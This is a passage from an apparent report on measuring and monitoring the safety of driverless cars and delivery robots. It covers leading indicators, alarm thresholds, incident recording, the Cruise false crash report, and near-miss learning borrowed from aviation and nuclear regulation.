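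The paper then raises eleven challenge claims against this argument, as the York method does against a safety case. For example, a large safety case has too many claims for each to have an SPI, early indicators may give too little warning, and engineers may fail to find the cause of a violation. To detect these problems, the paper proposes "meta-SPIs", which measure how well the SPIs work. One records harm that occurs when no lower-level SPI has crossed its threshold. If the grocery robot tips off a kerb onto a child's foot while all four crossing monitors look normal, the firm has found a hazard that its indicators do not cover. Another records a repeat violation that occurs before the team has finished analysing the last one, which suggests that the team is overloaded. Ratiu and colleagues present the meta-SPIs as a starting point and had not yet validated them.

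### Lagging and leading measures

Lagging measures count harm that has already happened, such as injuries and crashes. Leading measures count behaviour that tends to come before harm, such as braking late, failing to yield, or losing localisation (the machine no longer knows where it is on its map). The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, used this distinction in a 2018 framework for driverless cars. It also required measures to be valid, feasible, reliable and impossible to manipulate, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *RAND Report Offers Framework for Measuring Automated Vehicle Safety* (2018).

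Hard braking is easy to count, but the count can be manipulated. A developer could halve it by programming the car to brake more gently, and if the car then stopped later, it would be more dangerous despite the lower count.

UL 4600 does not accept lagging measures alone, as Ratiu and colleagues note. The British transport research company TRL came to a similar view when it studied how a regulator might monitor automated vehicles in use. TRL's *In use monitoring of AVs Outcome reporting* concludes that a single measure based on traffic safety statistics is not enough and recommends combining both types. Ben Simpson, a safety researcher at TRL, sorts the candidates for leading measures into six groups:

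- traffic offences, such as running a red light;
- breaches of the safety envelope, the margin around the vehicle inside which an object becomes a concern;
- driving style, such as speed and acceleration;
- incomplete trips, including system failures and departures from the ODD;
- how early the system recognises hazards and how it reacts;
- feedback from passengers and other road users.

The incident in which a robot stopped on a dropped kerb and trapped a wheelchair user would have appeared in the last group, and perhaps among the incomplete trips. None of the firm's crossing monitors would have detected it.

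### Testing whether a leading measure predicts harm

A leading measure is evidence of safety only if someone has shown that it predicts harm. Without that, a fall in late braking shows only that the robot brakes late less often. *From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026) takes two tests from earlier research on near-crashes. The measured event should have causes similar to those of a crash, and how often it happens should correlate strongly with how often crashes happen.

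The study applies the correlation test to hard braking by human drivers. The researchers, most of them at Google, used braking data from cars connected to Android Auto and ten years of police-reported crashes, covering about 100,000 road segments in California and 65,500 in Virginia. Hard braking appeared on 18 times as many segments as crashes did. After adjusting for traffic volume, road type, ramps and the number of lanes, the researchers found that segments with more hard braking had significantly more crashes in both states.

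However, the relationship was much stronger in Virginia than in California. The coefficient for braking was 0.23 in Virginia and 0.02 in California. The model uses the logarithm of the braking rate, so, assuming natural logarithms, a doubling of hard braking went with about 17% more crashes in Virginia and 1.4% more in California. One Californian motorway junction had more than 80 crashes in ten years and over 70 times the state's average motorway rate of hard braking. California's coefficient would predict only about 9% more crashes there than on an otherwise similar road with average braking. Hard braking may therefore help to find dangerous places, but it would be a mistake to calculate a crash rate from it, especially with a coefficient from another state. The braking data also came from a recent month and the crashes from earlier years, so the study can only detect risks that stay fairly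 stable, such as a bad road layout.

Judging a driving system is a further step from ranking roads. A cautious ADS might brake hard for plastic bags and seldom hit anyone, while a worse one drives past people it has not detected without braking. Simpson warned that some leading measures may apply differently to automated systems, and that there were too few data from automated vehicles to establish the links with harm. Traffic offences are among the more promising measures because they have a statistically significant relationship with collisions for human drivers. Simpson expected the same to hold for automated systems but could not show it.

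The choice of measure also depends on how two road users approach each other. Salah, Li and Wang (2026), in *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control*, reviewed 56 sources and found no measure valid for every type of conflict. Time-to-collision is the time until two road users would hit each other if neither changed course or speed. Its simplest version suits a car closing on the one in front, and a two-dimensional version extends it to crossing paths. Post-encroachment time is the time between one road user leaving a spot and another reaching it. It suits crossings and pedestrians but is available only once the encounter is over. The grocery firm could use it to review how narrowly cars had missed its robots, but a robot could not use it to decide whether to stop. All these measures depend on accurate records of each road user's position over time, and a tracking system that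 swaps the identities of two pedestrians can produce a false near miss or hide a real one.

### Why disengagement trends do not support safety claims

The most widely used leading measure for driverless cars has been the disengagement, in which a human test driver takes over from the ADS. Disengagements are much more common than serious crashes, many of them are near misses, and their rate tends to fall as the technology develops. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, think this trend is useful for planning road tests but argue that nobody should base a safety claim on it. Some of them had earlier fitted reliability growth models, which extrapolate a changing failure rate, to 51 months of Waymo's disengagements, and they consider these models a powerful way to forecast the number of disengagements.

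The number of times a human intervenes depends on the human as well as the machine. Cautious drivers intervene more often, and the count leaves out dangerous situations that nobody notices because no traffic happens to be coming the other way. The human's performance also changes as the machine improves, because people who rarely need to intervene pay less attention and trust the system more.

Suppose a car makes ten dangerous errors per 100,000 miles and its test drivers catch nine of them, disengaging the system each time. An update halves the errors to five, but the drivers have relaxed and now catch only three. Disengagements have fallen by two-thirds, but uncaught errors have doubled from one to two. A company could also lower the disengagement rate by telling its drivers to intervene less. Zhao and colleagues warn that using the rate as a safety indicator creates an incentive to improve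 it without making the car safer.

The other reason, which applies even to a perfect log, is that a trend describes earlier versions of the software, while the safety claim is about the version on the road today. Ten updates may each have made the car safer, and the eleventh may have made it much less safe. A model that extrapolates from the first ten will keep predicting improvement until the next failure comes unexpectedly early. To rely on the trend, a developer would need a sound argument that every update reduces dangerous failures, and the paper says that such an argument has not yet been invented and is perhaps infeasible.

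Comparisons of disengagement rates between companies are also unreliable. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) points out that California never designed its disengagement reports to rank companies, and that the rate depends on the test conditions as well as the system. The same car will probably disengage more often in a dense city than on a quiet motorway.

In April 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted new rules that dropped disengagement reporting, which its *Final Statement of Reasons* says "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Test operators instead report takeovers in response to a system failure, meaning a malfunction or degradation that stops the automated driving system from reliably doing its part of the driving. This excludes routine and precautionary takeovers, but a failure still goes unreported if an inattentive driver doesn't take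 over.

The new rules also cover immobilised vehicles, hard braking, collisions and miles travelled, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Researchers could combine these data to test whether hard braking predicts crashes for automated vehicles. But the DMV dropped a proposal to make companies explain what caused each braking event, because of the work involved, so it may be hard to tell a sensible emergency stop from a bad one.

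### Setting a threshold

Suppose that the grocery firm allows its robots to cause at most one injury per million road crossings. They make 20,000 crossings a week, or about a million a year, so even at the limit the firm should expect only one injury a year. It therefore counts failures to yield, in which a robot enters the road although someone else has priority, and assumes that one failure in 200 injures somebody. The limit is then 200 failures per million crossings, and the expected number in a week at the limit is

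20,000 × 200/1,000,000 = 4.

An alarm set at five or more failures a week would go off too often to be useful, because a fleet running exactly at the limit would trigger it by chance in 37% of weeks. An alarm set at ten or more would go off in only 0.8% of such weeks, or about once every two years and four months. These figures come from the Poisson distribution, which assumes that failures occur independently and at a steady average rate. Failures would not be independent if, for example, a dirty camera caused one robot to fail six times in an afternoon.

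Few false alarms come at the price of slow detection:

| Average failures per week | Compared with the limit | Chance of an alarm in any one week |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | At the limit | 0.8% |
| 8 | Twice | 28% |
| 12 | Three times | 76% |

If the failure rate were twice the limit, the firm would wait three and a half weeks on average for an alarm. It could add a second alarm that sounds at 27 failures in four weeks. This alarm would also sound falsely less than 1% of the time, and it would detect a doubled rate in about 83% of four-week periods.

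The York paper's trigger of 10% above the test rate has the opposite problem, false alarms, if the counting period is short. If the detector missed two pedestrians per 1,000 miles in testing (a made-up figure), three or more misses in the next 1,000 miles would set off the trigger. That would happen about a third of the time even if the detector had not changed. To keep the chance of a false alarm near 1%, each counting period would have to cover roughly 270,000 miles.

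The robot's weekly failure limit also depends on the assumption that one failure in 200 causes an injury. If the true ratio is one in 50, a fleet that averages four failures a week is injuring people at four times the permitted rate, but the alarm doesn't go off in more than 99% of weeks. The limit should have been one failure a week, with an alarm at five. If the true ratio is one in 1,000, the limit should have been 20 a week. A fleet averaging ten would be at half the permitted injury rate but would set off the existing alarm in more than half of all weeks, and the staff would probably learn to ignore it.

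The firm is unlikely to know the ratio of injuries to failures well. If it took the figure from 200 recorded failures, one of which caused an injury, the 95% confidence interval would run from about one in 36 to one in 7,900. The ratio can also change. If an update halves the count by removing only harmless failures, the number of injuries stays the same and the ratio becomes one in 100. And if a robot logs a failure only when it detects the other road user, the count will leave out failures involving cars it did not detect, which may be the most dangerous ones.

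UL 4600 highly recommends that developers compare the harm predicted from their leading measures with the harm that occurs, and recalibrate the measures. In one town this would take years. With the same robots in 20 towns, each with four failures a week, the firm would expect four injuries in ten weeks if one failure in 200 causes an injury, and 16 if one in 50 does. Ten or more injuries would be strong evidence against the assumed ratio of one in 200, but people would have been hurt before the firm found out. Starting with a pessimistic ratio and relaxing it as evidence accumulates would be safer. To be 95% confident that no more than one failure in 200 causes an injury, the firm would need about 600 failures in a row without an injury, which would take nearly three years in a single town at four failures a week.

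## Recording incidents and operating time

The grocery firm's weekly alarm works only if its staff log every failure to yield by the same rule and also count the crossings. TRL proposed how to keep such records in a set of reports for the British Department for Transport. The reports cover driverless shuttles and delivery pods that travel at up to 20 mph, but most of the advice would suit other machines.

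### Deciding what counts

*Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (Reed, 2022) sorts events into seven types, using definitions from an American study that fitted 100 cars with recording equipment for a year. The robot examples here are invented.

| Event type | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | Contact with any object, at any speed, that measurably transfers energy | The robot knocks over a bin |
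| Near-collision | Someone has to brake or swerve far harder than normal to avoid contact | A cyclist swerves around the robot |
| Safety-critical event | Someone has to take milder avoiding action | A car brakes firmly for the robot |
| Proximity conflict | A very close pass in which nobody reacts, apparently because someone is unaware | The robot brushes past a toddler who is looking the other way |
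| Non-conflict critical incident | A risky action that leads to none of the above | The robot veers into an empty road |
| Safety-relevant violation | A breach of a traffic rule with direct safety implications | The robot crosses on a red signal |
| Road rule violation | A breach that obstructs others but is not directly unsafe | The robot waits in a bus lane |

Reed does not specify how hard a vehicle must brake for an event to count as a near-collision, because that depends on the vehicle. Two operators' counts are therefore comparable only if both operators use the same threshold.

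Reed also grades collisions from level 1, such as brushing a kerb, to level 5, a serious injury or death, and treats only level 3 and above as lagging measures. One weakness is that a collision that damages property but injures nobody is level 3 only if someone reports it to the police, and level 2 otherwise. A firm that pays for a dented door on the spot would keep that collision out of its lagging measures.

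Definitions also differ between authorities. Suppose a driverless taxi brakes sharply for no reason and two cars behind it hit each other. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) counts this as a crash involving the taxi, because the taxi's braking contributed to it. Reed's definition does not count it as a collision involving the taxi, because the taxi touched nothing. If a pedestrian walks into the side of the stopped taxi, without injury or damage, Reed's definition can include the event but NHTSA's does not.

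### What a usable record contains

Perren, Balcombe and colleagues (2022), in a companion volume of *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance*, start from NHTSA's crash form and add questions about the safety case. Combined with Reed's categories, their proposals give a record with these parts:

- the type of event and its severity, under a written definition;
- the software version and the hardware;
- the time, place, weather and road conditions, and whether the machine was inside its ODD;
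- who or what was in control, including anyone helping remotely;
- what the machine detected, what it decided and what it did;
- the outcome, including anything that happened after the first contact;
- whether the safety case lists the hazard, and whether the company had accepted the risk without mitigation.

Without the software version, nobody can tell whether a crash is evidence about the software on the road today or about a version the company has withdrawn. A record of what the software detected and how it interpreted the scene matters just as much, as Perren and colleagues show with the death of Elaine Herzberg, whom an Uber test car hit in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Federal investigators found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but had classified her as a vehicle and failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. The dashcam footage that the public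 had seen earlier gave the impression that the car could not have detected her any sooner.

A list of detected objects and their positions takes up far less storage than raw camera and laser data. Perren and colleagues therefore suggest that vehicles could record the list continuously and save the raw data only around a triggering event. However, a person the software never detected will be missing from the list and may not trigger saving of the raw data.

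Operating time needs the same labels as incidents. Suppose a company's cars drive 20 million miles in a year, 4 million of them driverless, and have 12 crashes in driverless mode. The driverless crash rate is three per million miles. Dividing by the total mileage would give 0.6, a fifth of the true figure. A company that notes rain in its crash reports but not in its mileage log cannot calculate a crash rate for rain.

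### Deciding whether the machine was right

Adjudication means deciding, after the event, whether the machine behaved correctly. Suppose the grocery robot has a separate safety monitor that can stop it, and produces this log:

| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 14:02:10.0 | Starts crossing a two-lane road; software 3.2; automated mode; no remote worker connected |
| 14:02:11.0 | First detects a car in the far lane, 30 m away, at 36 km/h |
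| 14:02:11.2 | Monitor orders a stop |
| 14:02:11.6 | Robot stationary in the near lane |
| 14:02:14.0 | Car passes in the far lane at 36 km/h; no contact |

This incident should not be recorded as a prevented collision, because the driver might have avoided the robot anyway. If the robot had kept going, it would have been in the far lane from 2.5 to 5 seconds after it set off, and a car at a steady 36 km/h would have arrived after 4 seconds. But the driver held a steady speed past a robot that had stopped, and might have braked for one that was still moving. If the car can slow by 6 metres per second every second, a driver who reacted within two seconds of the robot's first detection would have stopped in time. A driver who took 2.5 seconds would have hit the robot at about 23 km/h.

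The verdict therefore depends on an assumption about the driver, which the firm should record next to the verdict. Analysts also have to rerun the robot's main software on the recorded sensor data, because that software might have stopped the robot a moment later without the monitor. They need no reconstruction to see that the robot first detected the car at 30 metres, not at the 60 metres claimed in the safety case.

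Incident counts should include unnecessary stops because they can hurt people. Reed describes a driverless shuttle in Utah that made an unnecessary emergency stop in 2019 and threw a passenger to the ground, cutting and bruising their face. Reed expects developers to make emergency braking very sensitive in vehicles with no backup driver, which makes unnecessary stops more likely.

The opposite error leaves even less trace. If a vehicle fails to detect a pedestrian who happens to stay on the kerb, it neither brakes nor hits anyone. HORIBA MIRA's *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (2022), an engineering firm's report for the same government department, recommends recording such a failure during testing as a kind of near miss. Once the vehicle is in service, someone would have to check recordings to find the failure.

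People who label recordings also make mistakes and interpret the same event differently, so ISO (2018) considers well-tested, standardised coding protocols essential. To check its labelling, a firm could have two analysts label the same sample separately and publish how often they agree.

### Why supervised miles need a separate column

Waymo used this kind of reconstruction on a large scale in its early testing. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) covers 6.1 million miles around Phoenix, Arizona. Nearly all were driven in 2019 with a trained operator at the wheel, and only 65,000 were driverless.

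Whenever an operator took over, Waymo simulated what the car would have done otherwise, using the software version running at the time. If the simulated car overlapped with another road user's recorded path, Waymo replaced that path with one from a model of human reactions, since the other person might have braked or swerved. Analysts then estimated the severity of any remaining contact.

The paper reports 47 contacts, 18 classed as actual and 29 as simulated. The operators prevented an estimated 27 of the 47, or 57%. The simulated share is higher, at 62%, because the 29 include two real contacts that would have been somewhat worse without the operator.

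Counting only the 20 real contacts gives a rate of one per 305,000 miles. Including the prevented ones raises it to one per 130,000 miles. Operators also changed the mix of crashes. Fourteen of the 18 contacts classed as actual were rear-end collisions in which someone drove into the Waymo car, which an operator can do little to prevent. Of the 15 angled collisions, the kind typical of junctions, 14 appeared only in simulation, as did 13 of the 17 contacts with at least a 10% chance of injury. Engineers who saw only the real contacts would have focused on rear-end collisions rather than on junctions.

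The estimate has a wide margin of error. Schwall and colleagues caution that a simulation can show what could have happened but not definitively what would have. They also report that more than 99.9% of takeovers led to no simulated contact, which implies at least 27,000 takeovers. If the simulation had wrongly shown no contact for one takeover in 1,000, the operators would have prevented about twice as many contacts as estimated. The estimate also reflects the software of 2019 and carefully selected, closely monitored operators, so it would be wrong to apply it to another fleet or to Waymo's current cars.

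A crash rate from supervised miles measures the software and the supervisor together. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found that automated cars with safety drivers in San Francisco crashed about as often as human drivers did. That result helps in judging whether the testing was safe, but it does not show how often the cars would have crashed without safety drivers. Supervision does not prevent every crash. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system* lists 16 crashes of cars using Avride's system, all with a safety monitor in the driver's seat. Supervised miles are good for finding hazards, but a company needs driverless miles or a reconstruction of every takeover to support a claim about driverless operation.

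### Remote help

A car with nobody at the wheel may still get help from a person. Perren and colleagues distinguish teleassistance, in which the software keeps control of steering and brakes while a remote person helps it interpret the scene, from teleoperation, in which the remote person drives. Waymo's label "rider-only" does not rule out help from remote staff.

Suppose the grocery robot asks for help at 50 crossings in every 1,000. At five of those 50, the remote worker answers "wait" when the software would have sent the robot out in front of a car. The firm's incident log would show 1,000 safe crossings, although the software alone would have managed 995. If the firm later gave each worker three times as many robots, workers would probably answer more slowly, and collisions could begin without any change in the software.

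Remote staff can also cause crashes. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, reports that Tesla sent NHTSA four more crash reports, one formally classified as a remote operator collision. Such a crash counts against the service as a whole but provides little evidence of how well the software drives.

To separate the two, a firm would have to log who started each remote session, what the software proposed, what the person answered, how long the answer took and what the machine then did. Analysts could then judge the session as they would a takeover by a test driver. Perren and colleagues want vehicles to record when remote monitoring and control are active, partly because a British Act of 2018 counts a vehicle as driving itself only if no individual is controlling it or needs to monitor it.

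### Errors in the count

Some contacts are never logged because the machine does not detect them. Perren and colleagues recommend inspecting each vehicle when it returns to the depot, or at least once a day. Automated scanners can check up to three vehicles a minute for dents and scratches. If there is any damage, analysts review the data recorded since the last inspection. But a vehicle can run over a pedestrian's foot without leaving a mark, so Perren and colleagues also suggest a telephone line or website where the public can report incidents. Traffic offences are even harder to detect from on board, because software that had recognised a red light would normally have stopped the vehicle.

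For privately owned cars with driver assistance, NHTSA's *Summary Report Standing General Order ADAS L2* warns that the manufacturer may not learn of a crash unless the owner reports it. Only some cars transmit crash data automatically, so a manufacturer with better data links can appear to have more crashes.

NHTSA's *SGO 2021 01 Data Element Definitions* warns that one crash may have several reports. Until 2025, the manufacturer and the operator might both have had to report the same crash. Now both have to file only if their information differs. Counting reports instead of crashes therefore gives too high a total and may show a false improvement after 2025.

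A crash that causes less than $1,000 in damage is exempt from reporting only if another vehicle hit the automated one. NHTSA still requires a monthly report if the automated vehicle struck something or was the only vehicle involved. The exemption filters out many minor crashes in which someone ran into a stationary automated car. NHTSA considers reports of such crashes less useful for finding defects, though it accepts that automation can contribute to a crash while the vehicle is stationary. For example, these crashes might be the first sign that a car often stops in awkward places.

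Redactions remove some of the most useful details from crash reports. According to Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, companies can claim confidentiality for the software version, whether the vehicle was inside its operational design domain (ODD), and the written account of the crash. Without these, an outsider cannot assess the crash or tell which software version was involved. Redactions also affect records of fatal crashes. In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, Hill and Parkinson (2026) describe an investigation that found three more deadly crashes in which a Tesla driver-assistance system was reportedly active, and question how much the public can learn from redacted federal records.

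IIHS, the American insurers' road safety institute, used the crash reports to compare driverless cars with human drivers and has asked NHTSA to require mileage figures in a standard form. NHTSA has not changed the order, which it describes as an early-warning mechanism not designed for normalised comparisons.

### What Cruise left out

The company that operates the vehicles usually holds the video, the logs and the only full account of what happened, and it can report an incident falsely. Cruise, a driverless taxi company, admitted doing so, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (November 2024).

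On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which ran over her and stopped. The car did not detect that she was underneath. It then tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet.

The next morning, Cruise employees described the crash to NHTSA in a video call without mentioning the dragging. They tried to play a video that showed it, but technical difficulties kept that part from playing. In the afternoon, Cruise filed its written report. The report had to describe events before, during and after the crash, but it also left out the dragging. Cruise gave NHTSA the full video the same day but did not correct the written account, even in the later report due ten days after the crash.

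Cruise admitted providing a false record about a 2023 crash with intent to influence the investigation. It agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine, set up a safety compliance programme and report on it annually. Prosecutors can revive the charge if Cruise breaks the three-year agreement. California also revoked the company's permit, and the state's utilities commission reached a separate $112,500 settlement over an alleged cover-up, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*.

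The omission removed the part of the event that mattered most to the safety case. A reader might reasonably have blamed another driver, whose collision led to the first impact, but the dragging was a failure of Cruise's own system. The system did not detect the person under the car and carried out a manoeuvre meant to reduce risk. An analyst who coded the crash from the written report would have missed that hazard.

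### Evidence the operator does not control

A mandatory recorder makes it harder to dispute who or what was driving. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, requires a recorder that stores a time-stamped flag when the system switches on or off, asks the driver to take over, begins an emergency manoeuvre or detects a collision. Perren and colleagues would add departures from the ODD, risk-reducing stops and the vehicle's location. Flags alone rarely explain a crash, but adding location and video also records where passengers went and who was on the pavement. TRL's *Operational in-use monitoring of AVs* (2023) lists a separate report on data privacy among the seven in the series. Deleting raw video quickly unless an event triggers its storage would limit the intrusion but destroy evidence of events that nobody had noticed yet.

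Insurance claims often come from the other party, who has a financial reason to report damage, so they can reveal a scrape that the vehicle's sensors missed. They don't reveal near misses or harm that nobody claims for. They also contain medical and financial details, so researchers would usually need anonymised data.

Police reports are independent of the operator but cover fewer events. In Britain, the standard police data set described in *STATS20 2024 specification* (2024) covers injury collisions reported to an officer. In the United States, Schwall and colleagues cite a government estimate that 60% of crashes with only property damage are not reported to the police. Officers also need to know that a vehicle is automated, so Perren and colleagues suggest distinctive number plates or markings.

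An outside auditor could see far more, including software versions and raw logs, without making trade secrets public. Perren and colleagues expect manufacturers to keep interpreting the data, because they employ most of the people with the necessary skills, and the regulator to audit how they do it. The public then has to trust the auditor without seeing the evidence. Publishing a consistent code for each software version would help, since researchers could group crashes by version without learning anything about the software itself.

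Penalties for withholding data can also discourage people from reporting their own mistakes. Britain's aviation regulator promises not to prosecute unintentional breaches that it learns of only through its reporting scheme, except in cases of gross negligence. The proposed British scheme for vehicles would use the same reports for learning and for civil sanctions, and Perren and colleagues acknowledge that these two uses conflict. The aviation approach seems better for honest mistakes, with criminal penalties reserved for deliberate concealment.

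Of these measures, random audits that compare raw recordings with the reports a company filed would probably do most to expose selective reporting. More data alone would not have corrected the Cruise report, because NHTSA had the full video on the day Cruise filed the report, and someone still had to watch the video and compare the two.

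## Learning from near misses

A company can also fail to pass on a warning without meaning to hide it. Someone notices a small failure, nobody is harmed, and the information goes no further. In October 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Washington's Dulles airport misunderstood how low they could safely fly and narrowly missed a mountain. United told its own pilots, but six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake in the same place, and all 92 people on board died.

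### What high-reliability organisations do

High-reliability organisations run hazardous operations with few serious accidents. From the 1980s, researchers at Berkeley studied American aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power station to find out how their crews managed it. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe condensed such work into five principles in *Managing the Unexpected* (2001):

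- Preoccupation with failure: people treat a small failure as a sign that something larger may be wrong.
- Reluctance to simplify: they distrust the first explanation, such as "sensor glitch".
- Sensitivity to operations: managers know how staff do the work today, which may differ from the manual.
- Commitment to resilience: crews practise containing errors and recovering from them.
- Deference to expertise: in trouble, the person who knows most decides, whatever their rank.

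On one aircraft carrier, a sailor reported losing a tool on the flight deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. Officers sent the planes already in the air to bases on land until the crew found the tool. The next day they commended the sailor at a ceremony on deck, which showed everyone aboard that it was safe to admit a mistake.

Operators of physical AI can't copy all of this. A carrier's crew works beside the hazard, but a driverless car may have nobody aboard. The people who notice its small failures are remote workers, depot technicians, passengers and passers-by, many of whom don't work for the company. A sailor's mistake is also limited to one person on one ship, whereas a software fault is present in every vehicle that runs the same version, so one near miss in a fleet of 2,000 cars may be the first sign of a problem in all of them.

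### Confidential reports and flight data

The TWA crash led to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA has run since 1976 with funding from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can report to it. NASA runs the system because it has no power to punish them. Its analysts read each report, sometimes phone the reporter for details, and then remove the names.

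To encourage reporting, the FAA waives the fine or suspension for a pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and files a report within ten days, though it can still make a finding of violation. This protection doesn't cover accidents, crimes, deliberate breaches, or pilots with another violation in the previous five years. The system has received more than two million reports. NASA warns against using them to calculate how often events happen, because reporting is voluntary.

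Many airlines also analyse flight recorder data routinely, without waiting for a report. Software searches the recordings for departures from normal limits, such as a steep descent close to the runway. In many of these programmes, only a "gatekeeper", often a pilot from the union, can find out who was flying and ask them about it in confidence. The crew can explain causes that are missing from the recording, such as a controller's last-minute runway change that led them to descend late.

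### Giving a harmless event a number

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) goes further and estimates how close each harmless event came to disaster. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) traces this work to a review committee in 1978 and the inquiry into the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. Eighteen months before the accident, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators cut back the emergency cooling water. They recovered in time, but nobody warned the operators at Three Mile Island about this near miss, and they also cut back the cooling water.

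The programme covers two kinds of event. If a safety component was broken for a while but nothing called on it, analysts calculate how much this raised the probability of core damage, meaning serious damage to the reactor's fuel, over that period. If something did upset the plant, such as a power cut, they calculate the conditional probability that it would have ended in core damage:

conditional probability = the sum, over every route to core damage, of the probability of the failures that did not happen, given those that did.

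For example, on 10 August 2020, high winds cut all six grid connections at the Duane Arnold nuclear plant in Iowa. A grid disturbance had started both emergency diesel generators 14 minutes earlier, and they powered the safety systems for 25 hours, until operators reconnected those systems to the grid. Debris clogged a strainer in one generator's cooling water supply, so operators bypassed the strainer. The reactor shut down safely, with no damage to the core.

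In their model of the plant, NRC analysts treated the loss of grid power and the clogged strainer as certain. They also assumed that grid power would not return in the first 12 hours, because it had not. They gave the generators their usual chance of failing, even though both had worked. The NRC's *Final ASP Analysis* (2021) puts the resulting probability of core damage at 8 in 10,000, about 440 times the level at which the programme counts an event at that plant as a precursor. The most likely route to core damage made up about 35% of that probability. In this route, both generators fail, then both of the pumps that can cool the core without them fail, and nobody restores power within 30 minutes.

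The estimate is uncertain, with a 90% range from one in 10,000 to one in 500. It would be about ten times higher if the analysts had not assumed that portable pumps and generators could help. They used placeholder values for the chance that staff would make mistakes with this equipment, and multiplying those values by five more than doubles the estimate. Such estimates are better for ranking events than for predicting accidents.

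It is still very informative, because it separates risk from fault. The operator, Duane Arnold Energy Center, told a public meeting that the plant had operated as designed, and the NRC's inspectors found no significant violations. Both were right, but the plant relied on two generators and had no neighbouring reactor to borrow power from. Another NRC programme assesses the risk from operators' mistakes, and it would have produced no risk number for this event because nobody had made a mistake. The NRC later modelled a similar storm at eight other plants, according to its *Summary of Risk Analysis Results and Insights*, and sent the lessons to the industry in *IN 2021-03* (2021).

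The ranking matters because a few events carry most of the risk. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) counts 74 precursors in ten years, two of which account for about 65% of the total risk. On average, each of those two carried about 67 times as much risk as each of the other 72. Tracking only the number of precursors would have given all 74 the same weight.

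### A procedure for a fleet

A robot or vehicle operator can combine these systems. Suppose a remote worker at the grocery firm notices that robots on one street sometimes start crossing the road in front of a van when the sun is low. Each time, the separate safety monitor has stopped the robot. This has happened three times this week, and the firm's alarm for failures to yield is set at ten, so it has not gone off.

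The firm should take reports from anyone who sees the robots at work, including technicians, contractors, shop staff who load them and members of the public. The remote worker should only have to describe what happened, not prove that there is a fault.

**Protection from blame.** On one of the three occasions the worker was also slow to answer the robot's call for help. If reports go to the shift manager, the worker will probably leave that out, and the firm will miss a sign that its remote staff have too many robots to watch. Someone outside the management chain should receive the reports and remove the names. In a firm with six remote workers, the date and time alone would identify the reporter, so an outside body that serves several firms would be better. The firm should promise in writing not to punish honest mistakes, but the promise should not cover deliberate breaches or concealment.

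**Triage.** The first decision is whether it could happen again today. It could, so the firm stops crossings on that street when the sun is low. Then an analyst estimates how close the event came to an injury. The firm has assumed that one failure to yield in 200 injures somebody if nothing stops the robot. If the monitor misses one such failure in 50 (another made-up figure), the conditional probability of injury is

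1/50 × 1/200 = 1 in 10,000.

But the monitor uses the same camera as the main software, and low sun blinds both. If that makes the monitor miss half of these failures, the result is

1/2 × 1/200 = 1 in 400,

which is 25 times higher. The analyst also has to look for faults that overlapped. NRC analysts do this when, for example, a test reveals that one generator could not have run for the past month and the other was out for maintenance for five of those days. The firm might find that its remote support was down on one of the three evenings.

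A small firm has far less data on its components than the nuclear industry does, so it should treat these results as a rough ranking. It could investigate every event above one in 10,000 and a random sample of the rest, in case the estimates are wrong.

After a near miss during a delivery, engineers may soon find that the detector fails in low sun. If the investigation ends there, the firm will retrain the detector and learn little else. Investigators should also ask why no trial took place in low sun, who approved a monitor that shares a camera with the system it monitors, whether a technician had mentioned the problem before, and why the day's last deliveries have moved closer to dusk. Each answer could lead to a different fix.

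The hazard log is the firm's list of known hazards, with an estimated risk and controls for each. An investigation should close only when someone has added a hazard, changed an estimate or recorded why neither was necessary. Here the log needs a new entry for low sun. This hazard undermines two parts of the safety case: the evidence that the sensors pick up every car at 60 metres or more, and any argument that relies on the monitor being an independent safeguard. A named engineer then has to repair each part by a set date, and someone has to check later that the repair worked. The firm should also tell the remote worker what it changed, since people tend to stop reporting when their reports seem to change nothing.

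### What operators do now

Operators already have parts of such a system. Waymo runs a Field Safety programme and has published lessons from 20 December 2025, when a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco. By its account, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but they sent remote staff so many confirmation requests at once that answers came late, and some cars blocked the road. Waymo suspended the service and said it would change its software and emergency plans.

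In 2021 the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, published guidance on adapting aviation's safety management systems to driverless testing. American carmakers pool driver-assistance data through MITRE, an independent organisation, and drone pilots can report to NASA's system. But driverless taxi companies publish little about the reports their staff file or how many lead to a change, so outsiders can't tell how well the companies' programmes work.

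Other industries share more. Oil and gas companies send their international association, IOGP, accounts of events that could have been much worse. IOGP publishes these accounts, most recently in *Safety performance indicators* (2026). A similar collection for driverless vehicles would let companies learn from each other's near misses, which TWA could not do with United's.

### Nimrod XV230

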